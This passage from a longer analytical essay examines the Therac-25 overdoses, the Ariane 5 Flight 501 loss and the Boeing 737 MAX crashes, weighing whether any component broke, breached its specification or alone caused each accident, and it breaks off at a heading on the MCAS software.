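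While the machine waited for the operator to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. Each time, it added 1 to a shared variable called Class3. Another task read Class3 and skipped its check of the turntable if the value was zero. Otherwise, it made the check and blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place.

Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, and it returned to zero on every 256th run of Set-Up Test. The computer started its tasks every tenth of a second, so if Set-Up Test ran once per cycle, the software skipped the check for about a tenth of a second in every 26 seconds. On that Saturday the operator gave the "set" command while Class3 was zero. The software turned on the full beam with no target in place and no scanning, and the beam scattered off the mirror into the patient's chest.

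The console showed no dose. The operator pressed P, and the patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads in total. He died in April from complications related to the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer. AECL fixed this error by having Set-Up Test store a fixed nonzero number in Class3 instead of adding 1.

### Three overdoses without an established cause

These two errors account for three of the six overdoses. Leveson and Turner write that it is impossible to determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three. In Marietta, nobody investigated carefully, and the printer that would have recorded the treatment was switched off. In Yakima, by the time the staff decided that the first patient's striped burn was abnormal, someone had thrown away the trays that might have explained the stripes.

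| Date | Place | First explanation | What investigators later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | AECL said that an unspread beam was impossible | No cause |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Faulty microswitch | No cause, though software is more likely than a switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | "Cause unknown" | No cause |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Electrical fault | Missed edit |
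| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Software | Missed edit |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Software, after a week of hardware checks | Counter that returned to zero |

Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those in Yakima. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the cause was probably the same error as in January 1987. This is a reasonable inference, but no one reproduced the Hamilton malfunction.

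The machine's design made it hard to tell whether a component had failed. The computer kept no record of the readings it took from sensors or the commands it sent to motors and magnets, so an investigator cannot tell whether a sensor gave a false reading, the program sent a wrong command, or a motor malfunctioned once and then recovered. Leveson and Turner point out that people can therefore always attribute a software error to a passing hardware fault, as AECL did after the Hamilton accident.

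### The same bug in the Therac-20

After the second Tyler overdose, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. His centre used one to teach students. Since it had arrived, its fuses had blown and its circuit breakers had tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week, and then the failures had stopped for months. Borger noticed that beginners made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the failures to the bug that had killed the patients in Tyler.

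The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. When the software got the settings wrong, these circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug injured no one on that machine.

The same bug in two machines comes close to a natural experiment. The comparison is limited because the machines differed in more than their interlocks, and because Leveson and Turner do not report that anyone found the Yakima counter error in the Therac-20. But we know how the circuits stopped the beam, so the comparison doesn't depend on statistics.

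The interlocks also hid the bug. Blown fuses were a nuisance, and for years nobody in Chicago had reason to connect them with the software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. The Therac-20's clean record was not evidence that the shared code was safe, because that machine's circuits had kept the bug from causing harm.

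### Did a part break?

Reading A, that no part broke, holds for the Therac-25 in Tyler. Hager could reproduce the malfunction at will, and AECL produced a similar one on its own machine, so a worn or damaged part was not the cause. The measuring chambers were undamaged but gave false readings because they received more radiation than they could measure. The evidence is a little weaker for the second Yakima accident. AECL's hardware tests found nothing wrong, and the counter error could explain the overdose, but investigators could not reproduce it. We can't tell from the record whether a part broke in the first three overdoses.

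Even in Tyler, whether reading A holds depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we count the treatment room as the system, a part had broken. The operator sat outside the shielded room and could see and hear the patient only through a video display and an intercom. On 21 March the display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. A working intercom would not have prevented the first burst, but the operator might have heard the patient and not pressed P.

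### Can code breach a specification that nobody can find?

Reading B, that no part departed from its specification, is harder to judge. The FDA kept asking for software documentation. In July 1987, more than a year after the Tyler overdoses, AECL told users that the documentation was a low priority and that the FDA would not receive it in any form for more than another year. Witchel, in the university lecture slides *Therac-25*, describes the machine as trying to satisfy a number of properties "without ever formally stating" what they were.

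If a program with no written specification cannot depart from one, then reading B is true, but any manufacturer could also guarantee that its components always conform by never writing down what they should do. A programmer who works alone may also have a specification that is only in his head.

Unwritten specifications have the opposite problem, because after any accident someone can say that the builders obviously meant the component not to do that, which would make reading B false every time. To avoid this, we need evidence of the programmer's intent that predates the accident and does not depend on the harm.

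The code itself contains some evidence of what it was meant to do. The delay routine in the Tyler software checked for edits while the magnets were settling, which would be pointless unless the program was supposed to respond to them. But the programmer put the instruction that turned off the check's flag in the wrong place, so the check stopped working after its first run. AECL's repair included moving that instruction to the point where all the magnets were ready. The Yakima software contained a check meant to stop the beam when the turntable was out of position, but the counter disabled it on one run in 256. In both cases, an error in one part of the code kept another part from doing what it was plainly written to do. On this evidence, reading B is false for the two Tyler overdoses and the second Yakima one, even without a written specification.

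Other flaws in the program don't pass this test. The programmer treated data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the command line, which was a bad rule but may have been the one he intended. The program also never compared the beam settings with the turntable position. That was dangerous, but we have no evidence that anyone had ever called for such a check. A written specification might have shown whether the code departed from the plan in these cases or the plan itself was flawed.

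US law did not require the FDA to answer this question. Under *21 CFR 1003.2* (1973), a federal regulation on products that emit radiation, a machine such as the Therac-25 is defective if it does not conform to its design specifications for radiation, if it emits unnecessary and dangerous radiation "without regard to the design specifications", or if it does not accomplish its intended purpose. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and again in February 1987, when it wrote of "a second software defect". Such a finding applies to the whole machine, so it establishes that the machine violated its requirement, which nobody doubts, but not which component departed from what.

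### Was one fault enough?

Under Reading C, no single part's fault was enough to cause the loss. At Tyler, the operating conditions were what AECL had expected. The operator made a common typing mistake and corrected it with the editing key AECL had provided, working as quickly as an experienced operator would. The circuit meant to shut off the high voltage worked as designed, but it waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose.

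The software's fault was therefore enough to cause the accidents in the machine that AECL built. Leveson and Turner make the same point, writing that removing the hardware interlocks turned the software into "a single point of failure". Reading C can still be defended by counting the missing interlocks as a second fault, but the Therac-25 then had two faults.

### Two statements by Leveson and Turner

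Near the beginning of their paper, Leveson and Turner write that "most accidents are system accidents", which stem from complex interactions between components and activities. Near the end, they write that the Therac-25 accidents were "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved", since most accidents involving computers come from errors in the software requirements. People who argue that no component failed in the Therac-25 can quote the first statement, and people who disagree can quote the second.

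The statements are compatible. The first describes how accidents come about and doesn't imply that the interacting components were sound. The Tyler deaths required a complex interaction between a coding error, a machine without the old interlocks, an error message that nobody at the hospital could interpret, a pause that operators could dismiss with one key, and a company that denied knowing of earlier overdoses. The statements would contradict each other only if "system accident" meant an accident without any component failure, and the 1993 definition doesn't require that.

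The coding errors also involved interactions between parts of the program. In Yakima, one routine added 1 to a number, and another skipped a check when the number was zero. Either rule could look sensible to someone who read only that routine. The overdose starts to look like one of Leveson's component interaction accidents if each routine counts as a component, but if the whole program is the component, it did not do its job. Leveson and Turner take the second view, and write that engineers should treat software as a single component when they ask whether one failure could cause an accident.

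They do play down the coding errors in another way, by calling them less important than the unsafe design of the software as a whole. The Therac-20 partly supports this view, since the Tyler bug did no harm in that machine. But a Therac-25 without the bug would not have harmed the Tyler patients either. The overdoses required both the bug and the missing interlocks, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. A better argument for putting the design first is that an engineer can verify that an interlock is present, but nobody could verify that the program had no more bugs. The director of the FDA's radiological products division wrote in February 1987 that it was impossible for his centre to find every way the software could fail.

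Leveson's 2017 article repeats the general claim about requirements but omits the 1993 paper's remark that the Therac-25 was an exception. A reader who knows only the later article could easily take the Therac-25 as a typical case.

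## Ariane 5: a unit that followed its specification

Unlike the Therac-25, Ariane 5 had a written specification for the component at the centre of the accident, so Lions and the board could compare the component with it. After the rocket destroyed itself, debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna near the launch pad at Kourou, and searchers found both of the units that had shut down. Their memories still held a record of what had gone wrong. When engineers later ran the software in a simulation of the real flight, it stopped in the same way. The sequence of events is therefore about as certain as it can be for any accident, and the arguments, which began soon after the launch, have been over what to call it. The failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs (370 million dollars) and caused a year's delay, according to *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996).

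### The flight

Each of the two units was an inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer to work out where the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. A separate flight computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the main engine and the two boosters. If the flight computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the backup at once.

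| Seconds after the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, but a routine for aligning them keeps running |
| 0 | The main engine receives the command to ignite |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| About 37 to 39 | The nozzles swing as far as they can, and the rocket turns more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air |
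| 39 | The boosters tear loose, and the rocket destroys itself, as its designers intended in such a case |

The alignment routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias as a measure of its own precision. This number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software stored it in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias became too large to convert.

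The processor responded with an exception. Under the specification, a unit that detected any exception had to report a failure on the data line to the flight computer, save a record of the circumstances and shut down its processor. The backup did this first. When the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, the flight computer had nothing to switch to. (The figure of 72 milliseconds that sometimes appears for this gap is the length of one data cycle, and the backup had stopped during the previous cycle.)

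The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern of bits instead of measurements. The flight computer read the pattern as flight data, calculated that the rocket was far off course, and made a large correction for a deviation that had not happened.

A wrong value for the bias would probably have done no harm, because nothing needed it after lift-off. The shutdown destroyed the rocket. Lions and the board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A unit cannot restart in flight because working out the rocket's attitude again from nothing is too difficult.

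### Seven variables and four protections

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding code to handle values that don't fit. This takes processor time, and the engineers had set themselves a limit of 80 percent of the computer's capacity. They examined every operation that might cause an exception and found seven variables that could be too large to convert. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

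The engineers were right about Ariane 4, because on its trajectory the bias could not reach the limit during the 40 seconds of flight when the routine ran. But Lions and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and wrote that nobody had fully understood what values the bias could take after lift-off. The engineers had reached a true conclusion without adequate grounds. If they had based it on a calculation from the Ariane 4 trajectory, a new trajectory would have been an obvious reason to repeat the calculation.

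Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together. However, the source code contained no justification for it, and the project had so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the assumption.

### A routine with nothing to do

Before launch, an inertial unit has to find the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The alignment routine that does this is designed for a rocket standing still. In flight, the routine treats the rocket's movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

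Ariane 4's engineers did have a reason to keep the alignment routine running. The rocket's inertial units entered flight mode 9 seconds before ignition, and a late hold in the countdown would normally have meant aligning them again. That took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in that time. The engineers let the routine continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. This helped once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Leveson comments that even on Ariane 4 the feature was useful but not required.

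Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The team kept it so that the two rockets would share software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change a program that worked. Flight mode on Ariane 5 began 3 seconds before the ignition command, so the routine was due to end 47 seconds after the command. The units shut down about 10 seconds before the routine was due to end.

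### What the specification omitted

The decision to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification also determined how the supplier tested the unit. The supplier tested it in environmental conditions harsher than those it would meet on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. Such a test could have been done on the ground by feeding the unit artificial accelerometer signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Lions board concluded that it would have exposed the problem.

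The engineers had another chance to find the problem when they simulated the whole flight control system. They had planned to include real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The models were written to behave like working units, so they were unlikely to reveal that a real one would stop. The engineers made this choice because they considered the units fully qualified already and doubted that artificial signals would be precise enough to test the navigation software. The units also worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which made them awkward to combine. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that a system test with less accurate signals would have been better than one without the units.

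The unit's specification also did not state any restrictions arising from the supplier's implementation, such as a maximum horizontal bias. The supplier lacked the trajectory and the rocket's builders lacked a stated limit, so neither could compare the two. The unit could meet its specification and still be unfit for Ariane 5, because the specification was not enough to guarantee what the rocket required.

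### Why two units were no safer than one

The decision to shut down a computer in mid-flight follows from the assumption that computers fail at random and independently of each other. If each of two units fails once in 10,000 flights, both will fail in 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of flights, or once in 100 million. A unit that detects an error in itself should then stop before it sends bad data, because the other has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of working.

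The calculation is wrong if something can disable both units together, as the overflowing logs could disable the database and its backup. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2024), warns in its guidance on digital systems that a hidden design defect can survive testing until unusual conditions trigger it in every redundant unit. Software is especially prone to this because engineers copy the same code into every redundant channel, as Benner and Arndt explain in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*.

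Suppose the two inertial units share a design fault, and one flight in 1,000 creates the conditions that trigger it. Both units will be lost once in 1,000 flights, which is 100,000 times as often as the first calculation predicted. Adding a third identical unit would not change this rate, because it would have the same fault.

| Cause of loss | One unit | All of two units | All of three units |
|---|---|---|---|
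| Independent breakdowns | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Shared design fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A spare unit gives much less protection if even a small share of failures have a cause that disables both units. If a unit still fails once in 10,000 flights, but 1 percent of those failures have a cause that also disables the other unit, both will be lost in 1/10,000 × 1/100 of flights, or once in a million. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures.

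Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe common cause failure as positive dependence, which means that the probability of losing both units is greater than the product of the probabilities of losing each one. They say there is still no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. One definition from the nuclear industry requires two or more components to be in a fault state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. The units on Flight 501 stopped 0.05 seconds apart for the same reason, so they meet this definition if a healthy unit that has switched itself off counts as being in a fault state.

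On the real rockets, Ariane 4's trajectory could not trigger the shared fault, while Ariane 5's would have triggered it on every flight until someone changed the software. The fault therefore had no steady rate, such as one in 1,000, and Ariane 4's long record of successful launches gave no indication of the risk.

Le Lann argues that engineers need units of different designs unless they have proved that a single design is free of such faults. He also accuses the inquiry board of ignoring this weakness, because it described the rocket's redundancy as "considerable". The accusation is unfair, since the board also warned that losing a software function was hazardous "because the same software runs in both SRI units" (SRI is the French abbreviation for the inertial reference system). A different design might not have saved the rocket either. To do so, a second team would have had to protect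 the conversion or switch off the alignment routine, while working from a specification that omitted the same trajectory.

### Would anyone blame the software if it had been a chip?

Lions and the board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". In its summary, ESA also cited shortcomings in the "system approach concerning the software" to explain why nobody had found the fault in time.

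Le Lann rejects the board's conclusion. He distinguishes variables that exist only inside a program, whose ranges a programmer can determine, from variables that depend on the outside world. The horizontal bias was of the second kind, because it depended on the rocket's speed. In his view, system engineers, who divide the whole design into parts and specify each one, were responsible for supplying its range, and programmers could not be expected to guess it. He writes that the specification was incomplete rather than erroneous, and that the programmers correctly implemented what they were given.

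To show that software was irrelevant, he imagines the conversion built into a chip with the same limited space for the result. Flight 501 would have ended the same way. He thinks the board would then have blamed a hardware design error, and that this would have been just as meaningless.

Le Lann's thought experiment requires the chip to report an overflow as an exception and the unit to shut down in response. He can reasonably assume both, since he keeps the specifications fixed and changes only the technology. The experiment shows that the fault had nothing to do with the conversion being written in code. But an undersized conversion in every copy of a chip would still be a design fault, and calling it one would help engineers know what to look for. The argument is a good reason to drop the word "software" from the board's conclusion, but not the word "design".

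On the separate question of who was responsible for the design, the record mostly supports Le Lann. Several partners jointly decided which variables to protect and jointly left out the trajectory. Still, the engineers who analysed the seven variables knew that the range of the bias mattered, because they had asked whether it could grow too large. They answered without looking at trajectory data. Le Lann also writes, mistakenly, that the bias went to the flight computer and determined the nozzle commands, whereas the board describes it as an internal result of the alignment routine. The mistake does not affect his argument, which depends only on the link between the bias and the rocket's speed.

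In his later article on what he calls Ariane 4.5, Le Lann goes further and claims that the failure had a single cause, an omission from the specification. Somebody should have specified that alignment was unnecessary after lift-off, which only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could have done. If the alignment routine had been switched off then, there would have been no conversion and no exception. He considers this omission the root of the causal graph because no other cause comes before it.

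But the conversion was already unprotected on Ariane 4, so a mistake about what Ariane 5 needed cannot have caused the missing protection. The graph therefore has at least two roots. The rocket would have survived the omission that Le Lann describes if the Ariane 4 engineers had protected the bias. It would also have survived without that protection if the Ariane 5 engineers had switched off the routine.

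Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected five explanations of the accident, which he attributed to programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers. Each group was certain that the cause lay in its own field. Nuseibeh judged all five explanations valid and added a sixth, poor risk management, because the engineers had left out protection to save processor time and never reviewed that decision when the rocket changed. A colleague remarked to him that the people making these claims were researchers, and that practitioners were much less willing to accept the blame.

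### The argument over contracts

The best-known attempt to draw one lesson from the accident is *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997). It recommends that programmers state, for every routine in a program, what the routine needs from the code that calls it, known as a precondition, and what it will deliver in return. Meyer's company promoted Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers write these statements as part of the code.

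Jézéquel and Meyer reject bad management, the programming language, design, implementation and testing as explanations, and conclude that the accident was a "reuse specification error". The Ariane 5 team had reused a routine whose crucial limit appeared only in an obscure document. If the code had stated the maximum horizontal bias as a precondition, reviewers would have checked whether Ariane 5 stayed within it, and the crash would probably not have happened.

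Two steps in Jézéquel and Meyer's elimination conflict with the board's findings. Nobody had proved, even for Ariane 4, that the bias could not become excessive, yet they excuse the missing protection on the grounds that engineers need not check for something they have proved cannot happen. The specification required the unit to shut down after an exception, but they treat the shutdown as what usually happens when a program doesn't handle one. Had the precondition they propose been active during the flight, the excessive bias would have violated it and raised an exception, and the unit would still have shut down under the same specification.

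They did not rely on this use of preconditions, since they expected engineers to turn off the checks before the flight to save processor time. They put most weight on documentation and review, and Garlington (1997) focuses on these in his reply, *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. Garlington, who developed flight control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, noticed that the sample precondition checked a number that was already an integer. The real error occurred during the conversion from floating point to integer, so the check would have come too late. It also lacked a lower limit, although a large negative number would not have fitted into 16 bits either.

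A programmer could easily correct these slips in a short example. Garlington's more serious objection is that a precondition only states the limit. To find out whether Ariane 5 would exceed it, a reviewer needed the flight profile, which the partners had left out of the specification given to the supplier's reviewers. The main contractor's reviewers might have had it, but their company had helped decide it was unnecessary. Testing with preconditions switched on would have had the same difficulty, because a check can only detect an excessive value if the test produces one. Garlington thinks a realistic test of the complete system would have exposed the fault without any contracts, and the simulations after the accident support him.

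In a later online exchange (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), David Gillon further objected that the Ariane team had reused a whole inertial unit rather than a piece of software. He argued that people who select a unit from an earlier rocket do not normally read its source code, so a precondition written there would have helped them only if somebody had copied it into the unit's documentation.

Jézéquel replied to the critics on a web page where he had collected comments by Robert Dewar and others. He wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent such an accident, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting. This claim is more modest than the original article's "probably yes" and much easier to accept. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, had already agreed about clear interfaces but said that almost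 any additional care would have prevented the crash. The board had made a similar point without mentioning Eiffel. It thought that a statement of the unit's limits should be mandatory and would have revealed the conflict with the trajectory.

Ladkin (1998) reviewed the dispute and found fault with both sides. He reasoned that a system consists of requirements, design and hardware, and everyone agreed that the hardware was sound. If Jézéquel and Meyer were right to rule out design, they should have concluded that the requirements were wrong. Instead, they proposed adding notes to individual modules, which is a change to the design. Ladkin himself called the failure a requirements error, meaning that engineers had not written down the limit on the bias for Ariane 5. He also thought that Garlington had wasted effort refuting a claim Jézéquel and Meyer had never made, that contracts were necessary.

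Yet Ladkin's view was closer to their practical advice than to Garlington's. He argued that if the language had forced programmers to write "No Handler" beside the unprotected conversion, the problem would have been visible to the people examining the system's safety. He admitted that they might still have skimmed over it.

If the limit had been stated, reviewers would still have lacked the trajectory, but they would have had a reason to ask for it. We can't know whether they would have asked, or whether the partners would have reconsidered. The case for a realistic test is stronger, because the unit would have stopped in front of the testers even if no one had noticed the right line in a document.

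### Did anything fail?

Reading A, that no part broke, is true of every part involved in the loss. Investigators examined both inertial units and found the cause in a calculation that working hardware had carried out correctly. The flight had one unexplained physical anomaly. Starting 22 seconds after the ignition command, the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle varied about ten times a second. Lions and the board considered this significant but unrelated to the accident.

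Reading B, that no part departed from its specification, is true of the inertial unit. The specification explicitly required the unit to shut down after any exception, and it did. The unit could not cope with the new trajectory, but it still met the specification, only because the partners had left the trajectory out. This is much weaker evidence that the unit was sound than its compliance with the shutdown requirement.

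An inertial unit's basic job is to provide attitude data throughout a flight, and a unit that stops after 30 seconds has arguably not done it. The shutdown rule doesn't fully answer this objection, because a better program could have protected the conversion, avoided the exception and kept sending data. The objection succeeds if the unit's duty to provide data extended to the Ariane 5 trajectory. Any buyer would have wanted it to, so the unit failed by the definition that Avižienis and his colleagues use, but the partners had not asked for this in the specification.

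The flight computer is harder to judge. Lions and the board reviewed its program and reported no weakness related to the accident, but they did not explain what its specification required it to do with a diagnostic message. Le Lann blames an unstated assumption that a failed unit would stop transmitting. He concedes that correcting this assumption would not have saved Flight 501, since a computer that recognised the message would still have had no attitude data.

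Reading C is false unless we count two copies of a fault as two faults. Neither inertial unit could have destroyed the rocket by stopping on its own, because the other would have taken over. But both units ran the same program with the same design fault, and nothing else had to go wrong. The weather was acceptable, the engines worked, and the rocket was on the kind of trajectory its designers had planned. The program's original designers had expected Ariane 4's trajectory, which might be offered in defence of reading C, but the Ariane 5 team chose to reuse the unit and knew how fast their own rocket would fly.

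## 737 MAX: a bad sensor reading and software that obeyed its requirements

On both 737 MAX accident flights, the one sensor that MCAS was using gave a false reading, whereas the loss of Ariane 5 involved no faulty hardware. Investigators agree on that reading and on what MCAS did next, but they still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor gave a false reading. The answer affects whether we can say that a part broke or departed from its specification.

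### How MCAS worked

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than those on the previous model, the 737 NG. Its early tests showed that the new engines and their housings would probably make the nose too easy to pull up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. US rules don't allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, when the wing loses lift. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety board's final report on Lion Air flight 610, Boeing added MCAS to meet these rules. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots would need no simulator training.

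MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers, each connected to the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, so MCAS depended on a single sensor. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated.

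A false high reading set off the following cycle:

1. The computer compared the reading with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
2. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. The rate was 0.27 degrees per second, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian bureau's final report, so a full movement took about 9 seconds.
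3. Once the reading fell, MCAS would move the stabiliser back. With a sensor stuck on a high value, this never happened.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset MCAS.
5. If the reading was still high 5 seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to undo the whole movement each time. Partial corrections could leave the aircraft worse off than no correction. If a pilot undid only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of place after four activations and corrections. If the pilot never touched the switches, MCAS would not be reset, so the stabiliser would stay 2.5 degrees out.

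Boeing also had to disable an interlock. On every 737, pulling back on the control column cuts off electrical commands that would move the stabiliser nose-down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the column switches to let its commands through. A pilot could still resist MCAS by pulling back, but this did not stop it from moving the stabiliser.

### A sensor that read 21 degrees too high

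The left sensor on Lion Air 610 was a replacement. The original had a broken connection in one of its coils and worked properly only above about 60°C. On several flights in October 2018, warning flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings. On 28 October, the day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar installed a refurbished sensor from another airline's 737.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had replaced this sensor's eroded vane in 2017, recalibrated the sensor and recorded satisfactory test results. On both flights after its installation, the sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. KNKT concluded that the sensor already had this error when it left Xtra.

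Nobody could examine the sensor because searchers did not find it in the wreckage. Investigators who visited Xtra found that the error could have come from the company's electronic gauge, which could show either absolute or relative angles. A technician who left the gauge in relative mode could introduce the same error into both of the sensor's resolvers, the devices that measure how far the vane has turned. The investigators produced an error of 25 degrees this way.

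A test after installation should have caught the problem. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended equipment, so he used an alternative method from Boeing's manual, which meant moving the vane by hand and reading the angles from a computer. He did not record the values, and the photographs he later offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tried the same test on a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, it did not pass. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

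*Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed*, a paper that criticises the investigations, objects that KNKT turned a possibility into a firm conclusion. Visitors to Xtra watched a technician repair a sensor and reported no such mistake. The paper also points out that the aircraft had flight-control problems for weeks before it received the refurbished sensor. But the broken coil in the original sensor accounts for the blank displays, and the 21-degree difference appeared only after the replacement. The evidence that the refurbished sensor was misaligned is strong, but how it became misaligned is an inference. Xtra settled with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but disputed its findings. In a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the company said that the FAA's action did not indicate that it was responsible for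 the accident.

Nothing suggests that this sensor was broken. On the flight from Denpasar, its readings were off by about the same amount for an hour and a half, as a working but miscalibrated sensor's would be. But the error was far outside the tolerance of Boeing's installation test, so the sensor did not conform to its specification.

### Bird or electrical fault?

The left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went wrong suddenly. *Still Not Fixed* quotes the Ethiopian bureau's interim report, according to which the left reading reached 74.5 degrees within three quarters of a second, shortly after lift-off. The right reading never rose above 15.3. In the bureau's transcript of the cockpit recording, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at 05:38:43. Six seconds later the first officer called out "Master Caution, Anti-Ice". When the caution came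 up again about four minutes later, both pilots read out "left alpha vane", which is the heated vane on the left sensor.

EAIB said that electrical faults present since the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail, and that the sensor then sent false values. The bureau's statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, cites repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS "due to erroneous AOA input". Its finding 50 identifies the sensor's failure, not MCAS, as the trigger of the accident. The two statements are compatible because the event that starts a sequence need not be its main cause.

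The NTSB (2023) agreed with EAIB about the role of MCAS but said the evidence did not support an electrical cause. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and torn it off. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also pointed to an impact. It cited the sensor manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests, modelling and analysis of how the vane could break, which found that an impact was the only possible scenario. In this account, the blow separated the vane at its hub and broke its heater wires. The BEA says EAIB received these results in September 2019.

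Both accounts explain the anti-ice warning. EAIB holds that the heater's failure caused the false reading, while the NTSB and the BEA hold that the impact caused both the heater failure and the false reading. The warning came after the stick shaker, which fits the vane breaking first, but this is weak evidence because a warning circuit may take a few seconds to respond. A more serious problem for EAIB's account is that the heater is there to keep ice off the vane, so losing it just after take-off on a clear day would not by itself turn the vane or change the measured angle.

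The sensor's design also suggests that an impact caused the false readings. Its two resolvers measure the same vane independently. One sends its signal to the computer that operates the stick shaker, and the other to the unit that supplies MCAS and the airspeed display. On Ethiopian 302 both signals went wrong at about the same time. Damage to the vane would have affected both, but an electrical fault would have had to disturb two separate circuits and get past the monitoring in each receiving unit. That monitoring detected the broken coil in Lion Air's original sensor, and the aircraft marked the data as invalid and showed warning flags instead of acting on them. One example can't rule out every electrical fault, but it shows that a broken coil, the most obvious kind, produces different symptoms.

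*Still Not Fixed* cites the interim report for opposing evidence. In December 2018, when the Ethiopian aircraft was less than a month old, pilots reported erratic altitude readings and a roll while the autopilot was on. Three days before the crash, a fault shut down the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The captain's power outlet had also stopped working. These problems were a good reason to investigate the electrical system, but none of them explains a jump to 74.5 degrees.

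Each bureau's explanation also suits its own country. A production defect would be the fault of American manufacturers, unlike a bird near an Ethiopian runway. The BEA relied on analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in showing that its product had not failed by itself. EAIB's own report describes staff with shotguns stationed between the runways at Addis Ababa to scare birds away, so birds were a known hazard there, though this doesn't show that one hit the aircraft. An impact explains the physical evidence much better than a production defect does.

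The argument was also about procedure. According to the NTSB (2022), EAIB's final report differed significantly from the last draft the American investigators had seen, and it linked to an outdated version of their comments instead of attaching the current one. The NTSB took what it called the unusual step of publishing the comments itself. According to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), the BEA also asked for changes a week later.

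Above all, the BEA wanted EAIB to add that the pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or for unreliable airspeed, even before MCAS first activated. Instead, the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot. Take-off thrust stayed on, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots, which made the controls much harder to move. But the BEA also traced part of this to the damaged sensor, which kept the automatic throttle from changing to its climb setting. The pilots probably did not notice.

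### What the official reports show about the MCAS software

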